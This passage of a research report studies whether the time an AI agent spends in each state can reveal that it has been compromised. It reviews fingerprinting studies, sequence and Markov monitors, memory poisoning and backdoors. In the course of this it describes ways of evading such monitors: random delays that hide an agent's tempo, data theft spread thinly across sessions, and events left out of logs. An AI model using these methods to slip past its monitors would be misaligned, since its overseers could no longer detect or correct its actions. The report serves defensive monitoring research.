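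Organisations can also add emergencies to the training data, from past records or drills. The model would then raise fewer false alarms in the next emergency. But it would also learn that very fast approvals are sometimes normal, and would be less likely to flag them on an ordinary day unless its input shows whether an emergency is under way.

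## What do the timings of AI agents reveal?

The time an agent spends in a state depends on its model, its tools, the servers it uses and its operator. Several groups have used these timings to identify the model or product behind an agent, often successfully. There is much less evidence that timings can be used to detect when a familiar agent has gone wrong.

### Where an agent's time goes

A language model takes a moment to produce its first token and then writes the rest at a fairly steady speed. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models the time for an answer as the sum of these two parts, and adds the delays of tools call by call. With queues, the harness and the operator included, the dwell time in a state is roughly

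dwell time = queue + first token + output tokens ÷ speed + tool calls × time per call + harness + approval wait

The first three terms recur each time the harness calls the model. A retry adds another round of model time, tool time or both.

Suppose the refund agent plans with one call to the model. The first token takes 0.5 seconds, and the model writes a plan of 440 tokens at 80 tokens per second. Planning then takes 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 seconds, as in trace A. If the request first waits five seconds in a queue, planning takes 11 seconds, although the agent does the same thing.

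Which term is largest depends on the job. *JS²* (2026) found that agents that write and run short programs spent 99.9% of their time in the model, while agents that search the web and wait for pages to load spent 60 to 72%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports 71 to 98% of time in the model. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent that operates a desktop computer spent 76 to 96% of its time on model calls for planning and reflecting on its progress.

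Other agents mostly wait for something other than the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten applications and found that other parts took most of the time. One application spent 90% of its time running experiments. For the coding agents in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40 to 45% of the time and tools took 13 to 24%. Starting the agent and its isolated environment took the remaining 31 to 48%, so a monitor should treat start-up as a separate state. Otherwise, start-up time will inflate the first stay of every session. The harness usually takes less time, up to 9% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026).

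Calls to a single tool take similar amounts of time only if the tool does one job. In *AgentCgroup*, the duration of shell calls varied by three orders of magnitude, because the shell runs any command the agent types, from listing a folder to running a long series of tests. On a web-browsing benchmark, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. If delays were independent, a session with 20 such calls would have a 64% chance of including at least one of 70 seconds or more.

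*JS²* found that as more requests run at once, queueing replaces token generation as the main delay in model calls. A monitor that ignores server load could flag every session when the server is busy.

### Which delays a compromise would change

| Part of the dwell time | Ordinary causes of change | Likely effect of a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Other users' requests | Almost none |
| First token | Length of the input, hardware | Longer if the agent has read much more text; may change if someone swaps the model |
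| Writing output | A difficult case, a wordier model | Longer if the agent plans extra actions; may change if someone swaps the model |
| Tools and network | Slow storage or websites | Longer if the agent makes extra calls |
| Retries | Outages, badly formed calls | More of them if the agent tries to get around a refusal |
| Harness | Software updates | None, unless the attacker has altered the harness |
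| Approval wait | A busy employee, a lunch break | Shorter or longer if someone else is using the account |

Suppose hidden instructions in the kettle complaint make the agent look up ten other customers. Each lookup takes 0.4 seconds in the database. It also needs a short call to the model, which takes 0.5 seconds to produce the first token and another 0.5 seconds to write 40 tokens. The ten lookups add 14 seconds in total.

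A queue of 2.3 seconds before each of six model calls would also add about 14 seconds, but no tool calls. Recording each part of the delay separately would reveal the difference, but this isn't always possible. A harness that uses a model over the internet may be able to record only when it sent the request and when the first token arrived. The time between the two includes network time, queueing and processing of the input.

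### Identifying a model from its actions

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the timing studies, tests whether a website can identify the model controlling a visiting agent. The study ran 14 models on two tasks that involved answering questions with Wikipedia and two that involved finding products on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives the model screenshots of the page and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. Each model attempted each of the 1,050 questions and shopping requests once.

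A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and page changes, with times in milliseconds. The researchers calculated 41 features from each trace. Some describe timing, such as the average inter-event interval (the time between consecutive recorded actions), the time to the first action and the longest stay on one page. Others describe the actions, such as where on the screen the agent clicked. The researchers then trained a classifier based on decision trees to identify which model produced each trace.

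The best-known result is an F1 score of 96% for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one Wikipedia task. A model's F1 score combines the share of its traces that the classifier recognised with the share of traces assigned to it that were its own. Averaged over all 14 models, the score was between 73% and 79% on each task, compared with about 7% for guessing.

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how much each feature shifted the classifier's predictions on one Wikipedia task. The features with the largest effect were all measures of timing: the spread of the intervals between events, the average time between clicks and the time to the first action. These intervals cover the whole loop of observing the page, generating an answer and acting on it, so they don't isolate the model's thinking.

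Part of this timing could come from the servers. Nine models ran on the researchers' own machines and five ran on machines belonging to their providers or an intermediary, so for those five the classifier may have learned network delays and typical queues along with the model's own timing. To test the effect of server software, the researchers ran three models under two inference engines, the programs that run a model on a server. A classifier using only timing scored 0.80 to 0.85 when trained on one engine and tested on the other, and about 0.94 when trained on both, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The classifier therefore still worked fairly well after a change of engine, but the researchers didn't vary the graphics processors or the servers' location.

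Recognition also takes many events. Across the four tasks, the average score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 reached on complete traces. A refund session with a few dozen logged events might end before such a classifier became reliable.

### A change of harness, task or prompt

Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six models and a second harness, Browser Use, to measure the effect of the harness. Browser Use gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored between 0.80 and 0.83. Those trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing among six models. Training on traces from both harnesses raised scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

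Some of the timing comes from the harness's code rather than the model. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse on a test website. Skyvern, one of the agents, left an average of 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and its source code sets this delay to 10. Browser Use's code sets a delay of 18 milliseconds, but the measured average was 5.3, probably because the browser held keystrokes back and then processed them in bursts.

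Classifiers also do worse when tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' main experiment, a classifier trained on one of two Wikipedia tasks scored 75% or more on that task, but 41% or 50% on the other, depending on which task it was trained on. Scores fell below 30% when a classifier trained on Wikipedia was tested on Amazon, or the reverse. Pooling several tasks from the same site brought scores back to between 71% and 81%.

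Even new instructions can have this effect. The researchers told four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure, such as starting with one short search and checking results in order. The score of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44, while one trained on the new prompts scored 0.96. Rewording the refund agent's instructions could therefore make a dwell-time monitor's baseline obsolete, even if the shop changes nothing else.

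### What happens when an agent adds random delays

An agent could try to hide its tempo by pausing for a random time between actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by adding delays drawn uniformly from a range. A classifier trained on the original traces got much worse as the range grew. When they retrained it on delayed traces, its score largely recovered on all four tasks.

Suppose, for example, that one model waits 3 seconds between actions on average and another waits 5, each with a standard deviation of 1 second. A classifier could separate them with a threshold of 4 seconds. Adding random delays of 0 to 5 seconds raises each mean by 2.5 seconds, to 5.5 and 7.5. The old classifier now assigns almost everything to the slower model, but a retrained one moves the threshold to 6.5. The delays also raise the standard deviation of a single interval to about 1.8 seconds, but for an average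 over 20 intervals it is only 0.4, so the two-second difference is still easy to see.

In the experiment, the retrained classifier also relied more on what the agents did. Useful features included how widely the agent spread its clicks, how often it clicked links, and how often it pressed keys such as Enter or Tab. A monitor that uses only dwell times would not have these features to fall back on.

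The result also depends on having suitable data for retraining. A website owner can run known models with added delays and label the traces. A shop defending its refund agent would rarely have labelled traces from an attacker who added delays, although the delays would slow the attacker down.

### Request timing across six web agents

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, measured timing on the server, using the requests it receives when a browser loads a page. They tested six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They gave each agent the same instruction 30 times, to visit seven pages on a test website and interact briefly with each. For comparison, 30 people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers, which follow links automatically, visited the site 30 times each.

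A classifier that used only request timing correctly identified which of ten types of visitor had produced a complete session 85.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Its features included the gaps between requests, the request rate and the time spent on each page. During the first 30 requests, its F1 score was only around 30%. People were the hardest type to recognise, with an F1 score of 54%, perhaps because the 30 participants differed from one another more than 30 runs of one agent did.

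AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but timing still identified each with an F1 score between 72% and 79%. The differences in timing must come mostly from their harnesses or the machines they ran on, which fits the poor transfer between harnesses in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiment.

The agents also differed in consistency. Claude was fast and steady across sessions, and Gemini was slow but evenly paced. ChatGPT acted in short bursts separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 sessions lasted around 700 seconds, far longer than the rest. Kang and colleagues suggest that it was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. Waiting would be a state controlled by the operator and reasoning a state controlled by the model, but the two cannot be distinguished from request times alone. An alarm based on session length could also flag those 7 ChatGPT sessions (23%), even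 though nothing had gone wrong.

Kang and colleagues warn that timing may change with the task, website, network conditions and agent version. Their experiment used one website and one prompt, and they didn't test the classifier on later agent versions. The 85.7% therefore shows how well timing works when everything else stays the same.

### Irregular posting on Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some of its agents attracted worldwide attention by discussing their consciousness and founding a religion. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting times to investigate whether people were steering these agents. OpenClaw, the harness behind the agents, wakes each one at set intervals of at least four hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can also prompt an agent to post at any time, which should disrupt this rhythm.

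Li classified agents by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the mean interval. Agents with a value below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had the five or more posts needed for the calculation. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

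An agent can post irregularly without human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and has the same chance p of posting each time. The number of wake-ups between posts follows a geometric distribution, with a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of 0.71 and is classed as undecided. To be classed as autonomous, an agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

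Regular posting doesn't prove autonomy either, since a person can run a script on a timer. The agents that the method classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. One post per four-hour wake-up would allow only six a day, so many of them were probably following another schedule.

Li acknowledges having no set of posts for which it is known whether a person prompted them. Posting regularity was not associated with two other possible signs of human influence: promotional or task-related wording, and the type of account that owned the agent. Li interprets this as evidence that the measures capture separate aspects of human influence, but the same result would be expected if one or more of them did not capture human influence at all.

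The main support for the method is therefore a natural experiment. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. The exact times in the paper imply 68 hours, though a start one day later, on a date the paper also mentions, would give 44. The restart cancelled every agent's login. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, and that this validates the classification.

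This conclusion is doubtful. Every agent needed a new login, so an early return may show only that its owner was paying attention, not that the owner prompted its posts. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart and explains the rise by saying that autonomous agents resumed before people re-engaged, which contradicts the reading of early returns as a sign of human prompting. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% of classified agents that Li calls human-influenced.

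The shutdown itself could have produced the irregular timing. Li describes removing only intervals under one second, so the gap left by the shutdown apparently stayed in the data. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours and has nine such intervals plus one of 44 hours. Its mean interval is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.5. The method would classify this agent as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Every agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has such a gap, while agents that joined later do not. The early returners could therefore look irregular even if no person had prompted them.

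The study shows that agents on Moltbook had very different posting rhythms, but it doesn't show that humans controlled the irregular ones. Testing that would require agents whose owners log every prompt. A useful first check would be to remove the shutdown from the intervals and repeat the comparison.

### Identifying an agent and detecting that it has gone wrong

A classifier that identifies models is trained on labelled traces from each candidate model and picks the candidate that best fits a new trace. The shop usually knows which model its refund agent runs on, so its monitor instead has to detect whether a session departs from that agent's own normal behaviour, often without any examples of the attack.

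A hijacked agent normally keeps the same model, harness and servers, so the features that identify it, such as its pause before the first click, may not change while it copies customers' addresses. Even a perfect identification system would identify the usual model and raise no alarm. Conversely, the fixed browsing procedure made identification much worse even though no agent had misbehaved.

Identifying an agent's model helps most directly when the compromise involves replacing that model. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that builds up a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. They propose checking the agent's behaviour at run time against the model it declared. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest that this could work if the possible replacements are known, since their classifier averaged about 0.97 with two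 candidate models and one harness.

Detecting an unfamiliar replacement model would be much harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its traces from those of known models. On the ranking measure used in the Sock Shop tests, most models scored above 60%, and the highest score was 84%. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than guessing on three of the four tasks, with scores between 38% and 47%. The experiments also didn't compare a model with a tampered copy of itself, which could run at exactly the same speed.

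A stolen account can also involve a replacement, if a script takes over from an employee. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found that people left longer and more variable gaps between keystrokes than any of the agents did. This difference could expose an agent typing under an employee's name, at least until agents learn to type more like people. It would not help detect a human thief, or help when an approval takes a single click.

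Identification would help detect other compromises only if they changed the timing more than ordinary work does. The classifier's poor transfer between two Wikipedia tasks suggests that this would be hard to meet, since the change of task was harmless. The shop would probably need separate baselines for refunds and delivery complaints, and new ones whenever it changed the model, harness or prompt. The change in timing would also have to show up before the harm was done, which is difficult if it takes 100 events to recognise a pattern and two seconds to issue a refund.

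Testing whether these conditions hold requires normal and compromised traces from the same agent. Chu similarly argues that detecting attacks that unfold over time requires baselines for each deployment and a way to tell malicious changes from legitimate adaptation, and that nobody can calibrate the scores without known examples of attacks.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, using radio signals instead of logs, which an attacker who controls the computer can forge. To detect hijacked workflows, the researchers placed two radio receivers next to a laptop running an agent and recorded the electromagnetic signals from its processor and memory. Other researchers look for hijacking in the order of the agent's actions. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the system detected all 1,650 attack recordings and raised false alarms on 1.16% of 10,150 normal ones.

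The same kind of signal was a poor way to identify what the agent was doing. The average F1 score was 0.894 with three normal skills to choose from, but only 0.146 with 16, which included analysing a database and compressing logs. An attack can therefore be detectable even when the agent's skill usually can't be identified. However, the detector was trained on labelled recordings of attacks, so its results don't show how well new attacks could be detected by comparing behaviour with a normal baseline. It also used 320 features, many of them describing the strength and shape of the radio signal, so it's unclear how much timing contributed.

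## What do state models of AI agents already catch, and what would dwell times add?

Several recent monitors compare an AI agent's log with a state model of its behaviour, as a dwell-time monitor would. Nearly all use the order of the agent's actions and ignore how long each one took. In tests they often catch missing steps and forbidden sequences, although some of the reported numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody appears to have published a test of an HSMM on AI agents, so the argument for adding durations relies on results from older systems and on reasoning about particular attacks.

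### Turning a log into states

An agent's log is often a tree of spans. *A²E* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for agents, puts one span for the whole run at the top and spans for model and tool calls below it. A parent span's duration includes those of its children. If a 6-second planning span contains a 2-second database lookup, a monitor that adds up the spans counts 8 seconds when only 6 have passed. To measure dwell times, the monitor has to assign each second to one state, such as the state of the innermost open span.

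The monitor also needs a rule for which entries belong to the same state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels each message with the name of the tool it calls, or with its sender and type if it calls none. It then merges all points in the traces that have the same latest label. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the agent visits a single "search" state twice. This method produced models with 7 to 43 states on twelve public datasets. HMMs with the same number of states reproduced new traces about equally well, but their states have no names, so an alarm could report a long stay in state 4 without showing what the agent was doing.

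Other methods group steps by similarity or by risk. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns groups of steps that help predict whether a run will fail, so one group may contain several tools. That suits failure prediction but would be awkward for dwell times, because a state that mixes half-second lookups with minute-long page loads has such a broad distribution of dwell times that few stays look unusual. *ProbGuard* (2025) defines states by the values of variables that describe the agent and its environment.

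The choice of states determines whether an attack changes their order or their durations. Extra reading, as in trace B, changes the order if each record is a separate state, but only the dwell time if "reading" is one state. Other choices of state show neither change. For example, if the state is the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, the first of 25 customer records sets it and the other 24 don't change it.

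Fixed rules can also set time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules about the order of events from rules that limit how long ago an enabling event may have happened. For example, a shop could allow a refund only if an employee approved it within the last ten minutes. Such a rule limits the time between two events, during which the agent may pass through several states, and needs no learned baseline.

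### An HMM that looks for missing events

An agent that breaks a rule could hide the violation by leaving an event out of the log. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) to detect such omissions. The test system had five agents processing orders for an online shop. The hidden states are phases of an agent's work, such as validating, routing and confirming an order, and the observations are event types.

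The HMM learned from 8,000 normal traces with about 40,000 events, which the system produced in 12 hours. It raises an alarm when a trace's log-likelihood falls below the 5th percentile of the training traces. This rule detected 92.3% of omissions. An earlier version, which set a threshold on the number of events, detected only 71%, because many agents normally send events in bursts.

The improvement is hard to judge because Pathak and Jain don't give matching false-alarm rates for the two versions. By design, the HMM's threshold would flag about 5% of traces like those in its training data. They attribute the missed omissions to retries and fallbacks absent from the training data, which is puzzling because unfamiliar sequences should have a low likelihood and cause false alarms, not misses.

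The method may miss the absence of a trace's last event. Suppose each of four events has a probability of 0.9 given those before it. The full trace has a likelihood of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the trace without its last event has a likelihood of about 0.73. Removing the last event can never lower the likelihood unless the model explicitly represents the end of the trace. A dwell-time model could help, because if confirmation normally follows routing within two seconds, 30 seconds without it is suspicious. The events in this system already have time stamps, but the HMM uses only their types.

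### An automaton of permitted sequences

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds an automaton from logs of verified normal runs. The automaton specifies which tools may follow one another, in what context, and with what parameters. A gateway checks each tool call against it, which adds 2.2 milliseconds per call.

With the automaton in place, an average of 5.6% of attacks succeeded across five scenarios from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% for a scanner that checks each call separately, and no multi-step attack succeeded. The automaton also made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail.

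Dang then generated 1,000 sequences with data-stealing calls spliced in. The automaton permitted the order of calls in only 14, and the parameter checks blocked all 14. With so few cases, the true share that gets past the parameter checks could still be as high as 23%. Where the parameter limits were out of date, replacing words with synonyms evaded them 18% of the time.

For an agent with a fixed workflow, checking only the sequence of states apparently misses few kinds of anomaly, and checking content may be the best way to catch the rest. For instance, checking that the bank account exactly matches the one on the original order would catch the swapped account.

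TraceAegis, which also checks order and content, achieved F1 scores of 0.93 in simulated healthcare and 0.96 in simulated procurement. Liu and colleagues used 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each setting. Every abnormal trace broke the order or logic of the work, both of which the method checks. The test included no attacks that changed only the timing.

### A Markov chain of accumulated risk

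*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models how individually acceptable actions can add up to a violation, such as reading customer data and then emailing a summary that contains it. It defines an agent's state by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Rules assign each combination one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

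Running Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks produced 357 traces. A Markov chain for each type of task estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and the monitor intervenes when this chance crosses a threshold. On 72 test traces, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with 11.8% false alarms.

Much of this performance could come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 traces of research and communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every trace in the first two groups, without examining the agent's behaviour, would do about as well as the monitor. Over the whole dataset, it would detect 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe traces (11.7%).

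In the chain, dwell times are counted in steps and follow a geometric distribution. At the "critical" level, just below a violation, an agent stays for another step with probability 0.93, which implies an average stay of about 14 steps, but the average trace had only 8.3 steps. Many of these stays must therefore end because the agent finishes its task, and the chain has no state for finishing. Dhodapkar and Pishori's conclusion that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety depends on this omission, because an agent that issues a refund and stops never takes the further steps assumed in the calculation.

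### Poisoned memory and an AUC of 0.99

In a memory-poisoning attack, the agent stores a malicious instruction from a document and acts on it in a later session. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a classifier could detect such attacks from the agent's tool calls. The classifier scored 0.99 on AUC, the ranking measure used in the Sock Shop tests. Guessing scores 0.5.

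This figure measures how well the classifier separated the 1,919 sessions in which the agent emailed the attacker from the 601 in which it did not. All 2,520 sessions had a poisoned memory, so the figure does not show how well the classifier separates attacked sessions from normal ones. One simple rule, which checks whether the agent recalls something from memory before sending an email, reached 0.956 by itself.

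Normal agents also look things up before they write to someone. When Leong tested the method on normal sessions, false-alarm rates ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%, and he withdrew his earlier recommendation to use it as a filter. Even when it also checked the recipient, it flagged 45% of legitimate external emails. The classifier had also learned very little that would generalise, since the sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of features and a lookup table did equally well.

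The log had time stamps, but Leong used them only to sort the calls. Durations might not have helped much, because recalling an attacker's address should take about as long as recalling a colleague's. A bigger problem is that when the harness adds memories to the agent's input automatically, a log of the agent's tool calls contains no retrieval. Recording the harness's retrievals as separate spans would fix this and make their durations measurable.

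### Does a Markov model fit agent traces?

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that builds a Markov chain from agent traces and runs two checks on how well it fits. The first compares a chain that remembers one state with a chain that remembers two:

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood and k the number of parameters. If Δ is positive, the longer memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

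*SAFETYDRIFT* reports average log-likelihoods of −0.631 with one state of memory and −0.546 with two, which allow a rough version of this check. If these are averages per transition and hold for the 2,375 training transitions, the total gain in log-likelihood is about 202. With five states, the longer memory adds at most 80 parameters, so Δ is about −404 + 160 = −244, and one state of memory is not enough.

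A model that fits the data poorly can still work well as a monitor. When Dhodapkar and Pishori gave their monitor the longer memory, its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Cho and colleagues found that a longer memory reduced their average AUC for predicting failed runs by 0.021.

TraceToChain's second check compares how many steps the chain and the real traces take to succeed. The chains passed on all seven sets of controlled traces, but they haven't yet been tested on raw traces from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used benchmarks, so it's still unclear how well Markov chains fit agents in ordinary use. Neither check measures time, so the results would be the same if every state in a trace took ten times as long. A dwell-time monitor therefore needs the separate test of exit chances described earlier.

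### Which monitors use time?

Payment companies often look for bursts of activity within a period, such as ten purchases in an hour. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, adapted this idea to agents but counted turns instead of hours, because they treated clock times as unavailable. One of their features is the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending a message outside the company. They used 12,000 synthetic interactions. Many real logs do contain times, so the limitation is not inherent to agents.

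*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) is the only one of these works to report a separate result for timing. It tries to link sessions in which the same attacker targeted different agents. On one dataset, the best weight for timing was zero. On sessions from LangGraph, a framework for building agents, timing alone did little better than guessing. Timing that fails to link attacks could still help detect them, because two sessions by one attacker can have dissimilar timings while both differ from normal use. But these results are a reason not to assume that time stamps will be useful.

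| Source | Time in the data | How the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak and Jain | Time stamp on each event | HMM models event types only |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Steps | Predicts violations some steps ahead |
| Leong | Time stamp on each tool call | Sorts the calls |
| Liu and colleagues | Relative order of calls | Checks order |
| Cho and colleagues | Temporal features of each state | Combines them with error rates, message lengths and others |
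| Yu and colleagues | Turns | Counts bursts and gaps in turns |
| *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* | Timing of sessions | Tests it separately; near random |

Searches up to early December 2026 found no test of an HSMM, or any other model with explicit dwell times, as an anomaly detector for AI agents. The searches were not exhaustive, and an unpublished system may exist. The nearest match, *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), uses a semi-Markov chain to model the running time of conventional programs. The chain lets the time spent in a state depend on the next state. This could suit approval waits, since an employee may take longer to refuse a refund than to grant one.

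### What the survey of agent security found missing

Chu's April 2026 survey covers 116 papers and lists "temporal anomaly detection infrastructure" among the things agents lack. This infrastructure requires tamper-evident logs that span many sessions, statistical baselines for each deployment, and real-time scores that separate malicious changes from legitimate adaptation. "Temporal" here refers mainly to attacks that develop across sessions or lie dormant, not to how long an agent stays in a state. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests such attacks.

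An HSMM could supply part of the second requirement, a baseline for one agent's dwell times. It would not make the logs trustworthy, and a low likelihood could result from either an attack or a new refund policy. Incomplete logs would also distort the baseline. Chu cites an audit benchmark in which every framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence about what caused what. If the event that ends a state is missing from the log, the stay appears too long, and the next one may disappear.

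### Six cases

| Case | Change in order | Change in dwell time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hidden work | Only if the log separates the actions | Longer | Evidence from ordinary programs; reasoning for agents |
| Looping | More repetition | Longer in total, though each stay may be normal | Evidence from agents for order; reasoning for dwell time |
| Skipped checks | A missing step | Shorter if someone rushes the check | Evidence from agents for order; reasoning for dwell time |
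| Stolen session | Possible | Possible | Evidence from payments and simulated employees; reasoning for agents |
| Slow data theft | Little in any one session | Little in any one session | Reasoning |
| Dormant backdoor | None before the trigger | None before the trigger | Reasoning |

Dwell times would help most when an agent does hidden extra work without noticeably changing its sequence of steps. Jones and Li's attack on a file server changed the timing of system calls while their order stayed almost normal. Similarly, an agent could use a single shell command to run a script that copies a customer database. The log would show one ordinary call that lasts several minutes. But the durations of shell calls already vary so much that a dwell-time alarm might need a separate baseline for each kind of command.

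Looping already shows up in the order of an agent's states. Cho and colleagues found that failed runs of one coding agent were 29 steps longer on average than successful ones, and that failed runs generally returned to earlier states instead of reaching new ones. A monitor based on this repetition achieved an F1 score of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84.3% of the runs failed. The monitor's AUC, about 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, is a better measure.

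Adding dwell times would not necessarily improve on this. If an agent alternates between editing and testing, each stay in a state can be of normal length however often the loop repeats. To detect the loop from dwell times, a monitor would need a state that covers the whole loop, as with the print program in the system-call experiments. These agent runs failed without any attack, so they are weak evidence of how an attacker's loop would look.

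When an agent skips a check, the step is usually missing from the sequence of states. Huang and colleagues checked an agent in a simulated shop against five rules for using its tools and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. Dwell time matters when the step is in the log but nobody did it properly, as when an employee approves a refund in three seconds. It is unknown whether a short wait reliably indicates a careless approval.

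A thief using a stolen session may use the account for different things or work at a different pace. Tolpin found a modest signal in the timing of payment data, and Rashid and colleagues found a signal in the order of simulated employees' actions. Neither study involved someone steering an AI agent. Fingerprinting, which recognises a model by its timing, would not help if the thief uses the shop's own agent.

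Slow data theft is hard to detect in a single session because one extra customer lookup adds about 1.4 seconds to a read that normally varies by 2 seconds. A running sum built for this shift would gain about 0.25 per read and cross a threshold of 5 after roughly 20 sessions, if the theft happened in every session and the monitor kept its total between them. If the thief used only one session in ten, the average shift would be 0.14 seconds, which a slightly slower server could also cause.

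A dormant backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that a particular input triggers. Until that input arrives, the order of the agent's states and the time it spends in each can look normal. Chu argues that monitoring cannot recognise the behaviour even after the trigger unless the trigger is known. This seems too strong, because a triggered agent that starts copying files could still raise an alarm for doing extra work. However, the monitor would detect the copying, possibly too late, and could not find the backdoor in advance.

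### An experiment to measure what dwell times add

To show that durations help, researchers would have to score the same traces and attacks with and without durations. Work on conventional web services offers a partial template. *Chain-Aware Encoding for Microservice Trace Anomaly Detection* (2026) took normal traces from a simulated ticket-booking system and made altered copies. It made one operation take 10 to 50 times as long in 690 copies, and deleted, swapped or duplicated operations in another 690. This separates timing anomalies from structural ones, but a 4-second read that now takes 40 to 200 seconds is too easy to spot. Real attacks on a running agent would produce more realistic delays.

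For the refund agent, each customer request would run twice, once normally and once with an attack. The model, harness and prompt would stay the same, and the normal and attacked runs would alternate in random order. If all the attacks ran on a quiet Sunday, the monitor might learn to detect quiet periods instead of attacks. The log would record queueing, model time, tool time and approval waits separately.

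Three versions of the monitor would use the same states and transition probabilities. The first would score only the order of the states. The second would also score the seconds spent in each state, but assume memoryless dwell times, as an HMM does. The third would learn a duration distribution for each state, as an HSMM does. Comparing the first two would show how much timing adds to detection, and comparing the second with the third would show how much more the HSMM adds.

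Each version needs its own threshold, set on normal sessions so that all three have the same false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues set thresholds for failure monitors in the same way, using a separate group of successful runs and aiming for 10% false alarms, and then measured the actual rate on new runs. At that setting, their monitor detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. For the refund agent, a target of 1% would be more practical. Testing on 4,000 new normal sessions would measure a rate near 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

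They also tested whether the order of steps helped, using a method that could be applied to dwell times. They compared their monitor with a version that had the same information about each step but no memory of the sequence. Memory improved their measure of accuracy by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points on two benchmarks and reduced it by 2.4 and 1.8 on the other two. The benefit of adding dwell times could be just as inconsistent.

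Every version scores the same attacks, so the comparison between two versions depends only on the attacks that one detects and the other misses. Suppose that, out of 200 attacks, the third version alone detects 24 and the first alone detects 8. The net gain is 16 attacks, or 8 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.7% of the time. The results should be separate for each type of attack, since a large gain on hidden work could obscure the lack of any gain on skipped checks. Slow theft would have to be scored over a series of sessions, and Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and its effect.

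As a control, the researchers could shuffle each state's durations among all sessions, normal and attacked, while keeping the order of states the same. If the third version still beat the first, its advantage would have to come from something other than timing.

An easier first attempt might use existing data. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes traces of agents with injected faults. Each span has a start time, duration and status, and the researchers removed fields that would reveal the fault. A typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, which is enough to compare the three versions if the data includes enough normal runs. Because the faults are not attacks, a positive result would show only that dwell times help detect malfunctioning agents.

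## How many of the alarms would be false?

A false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough for an experiment that compares monitors. In daily use, the same rate could mean that more than 99% of alarms are false, because normal sessions vastly outnumber compromised ones.

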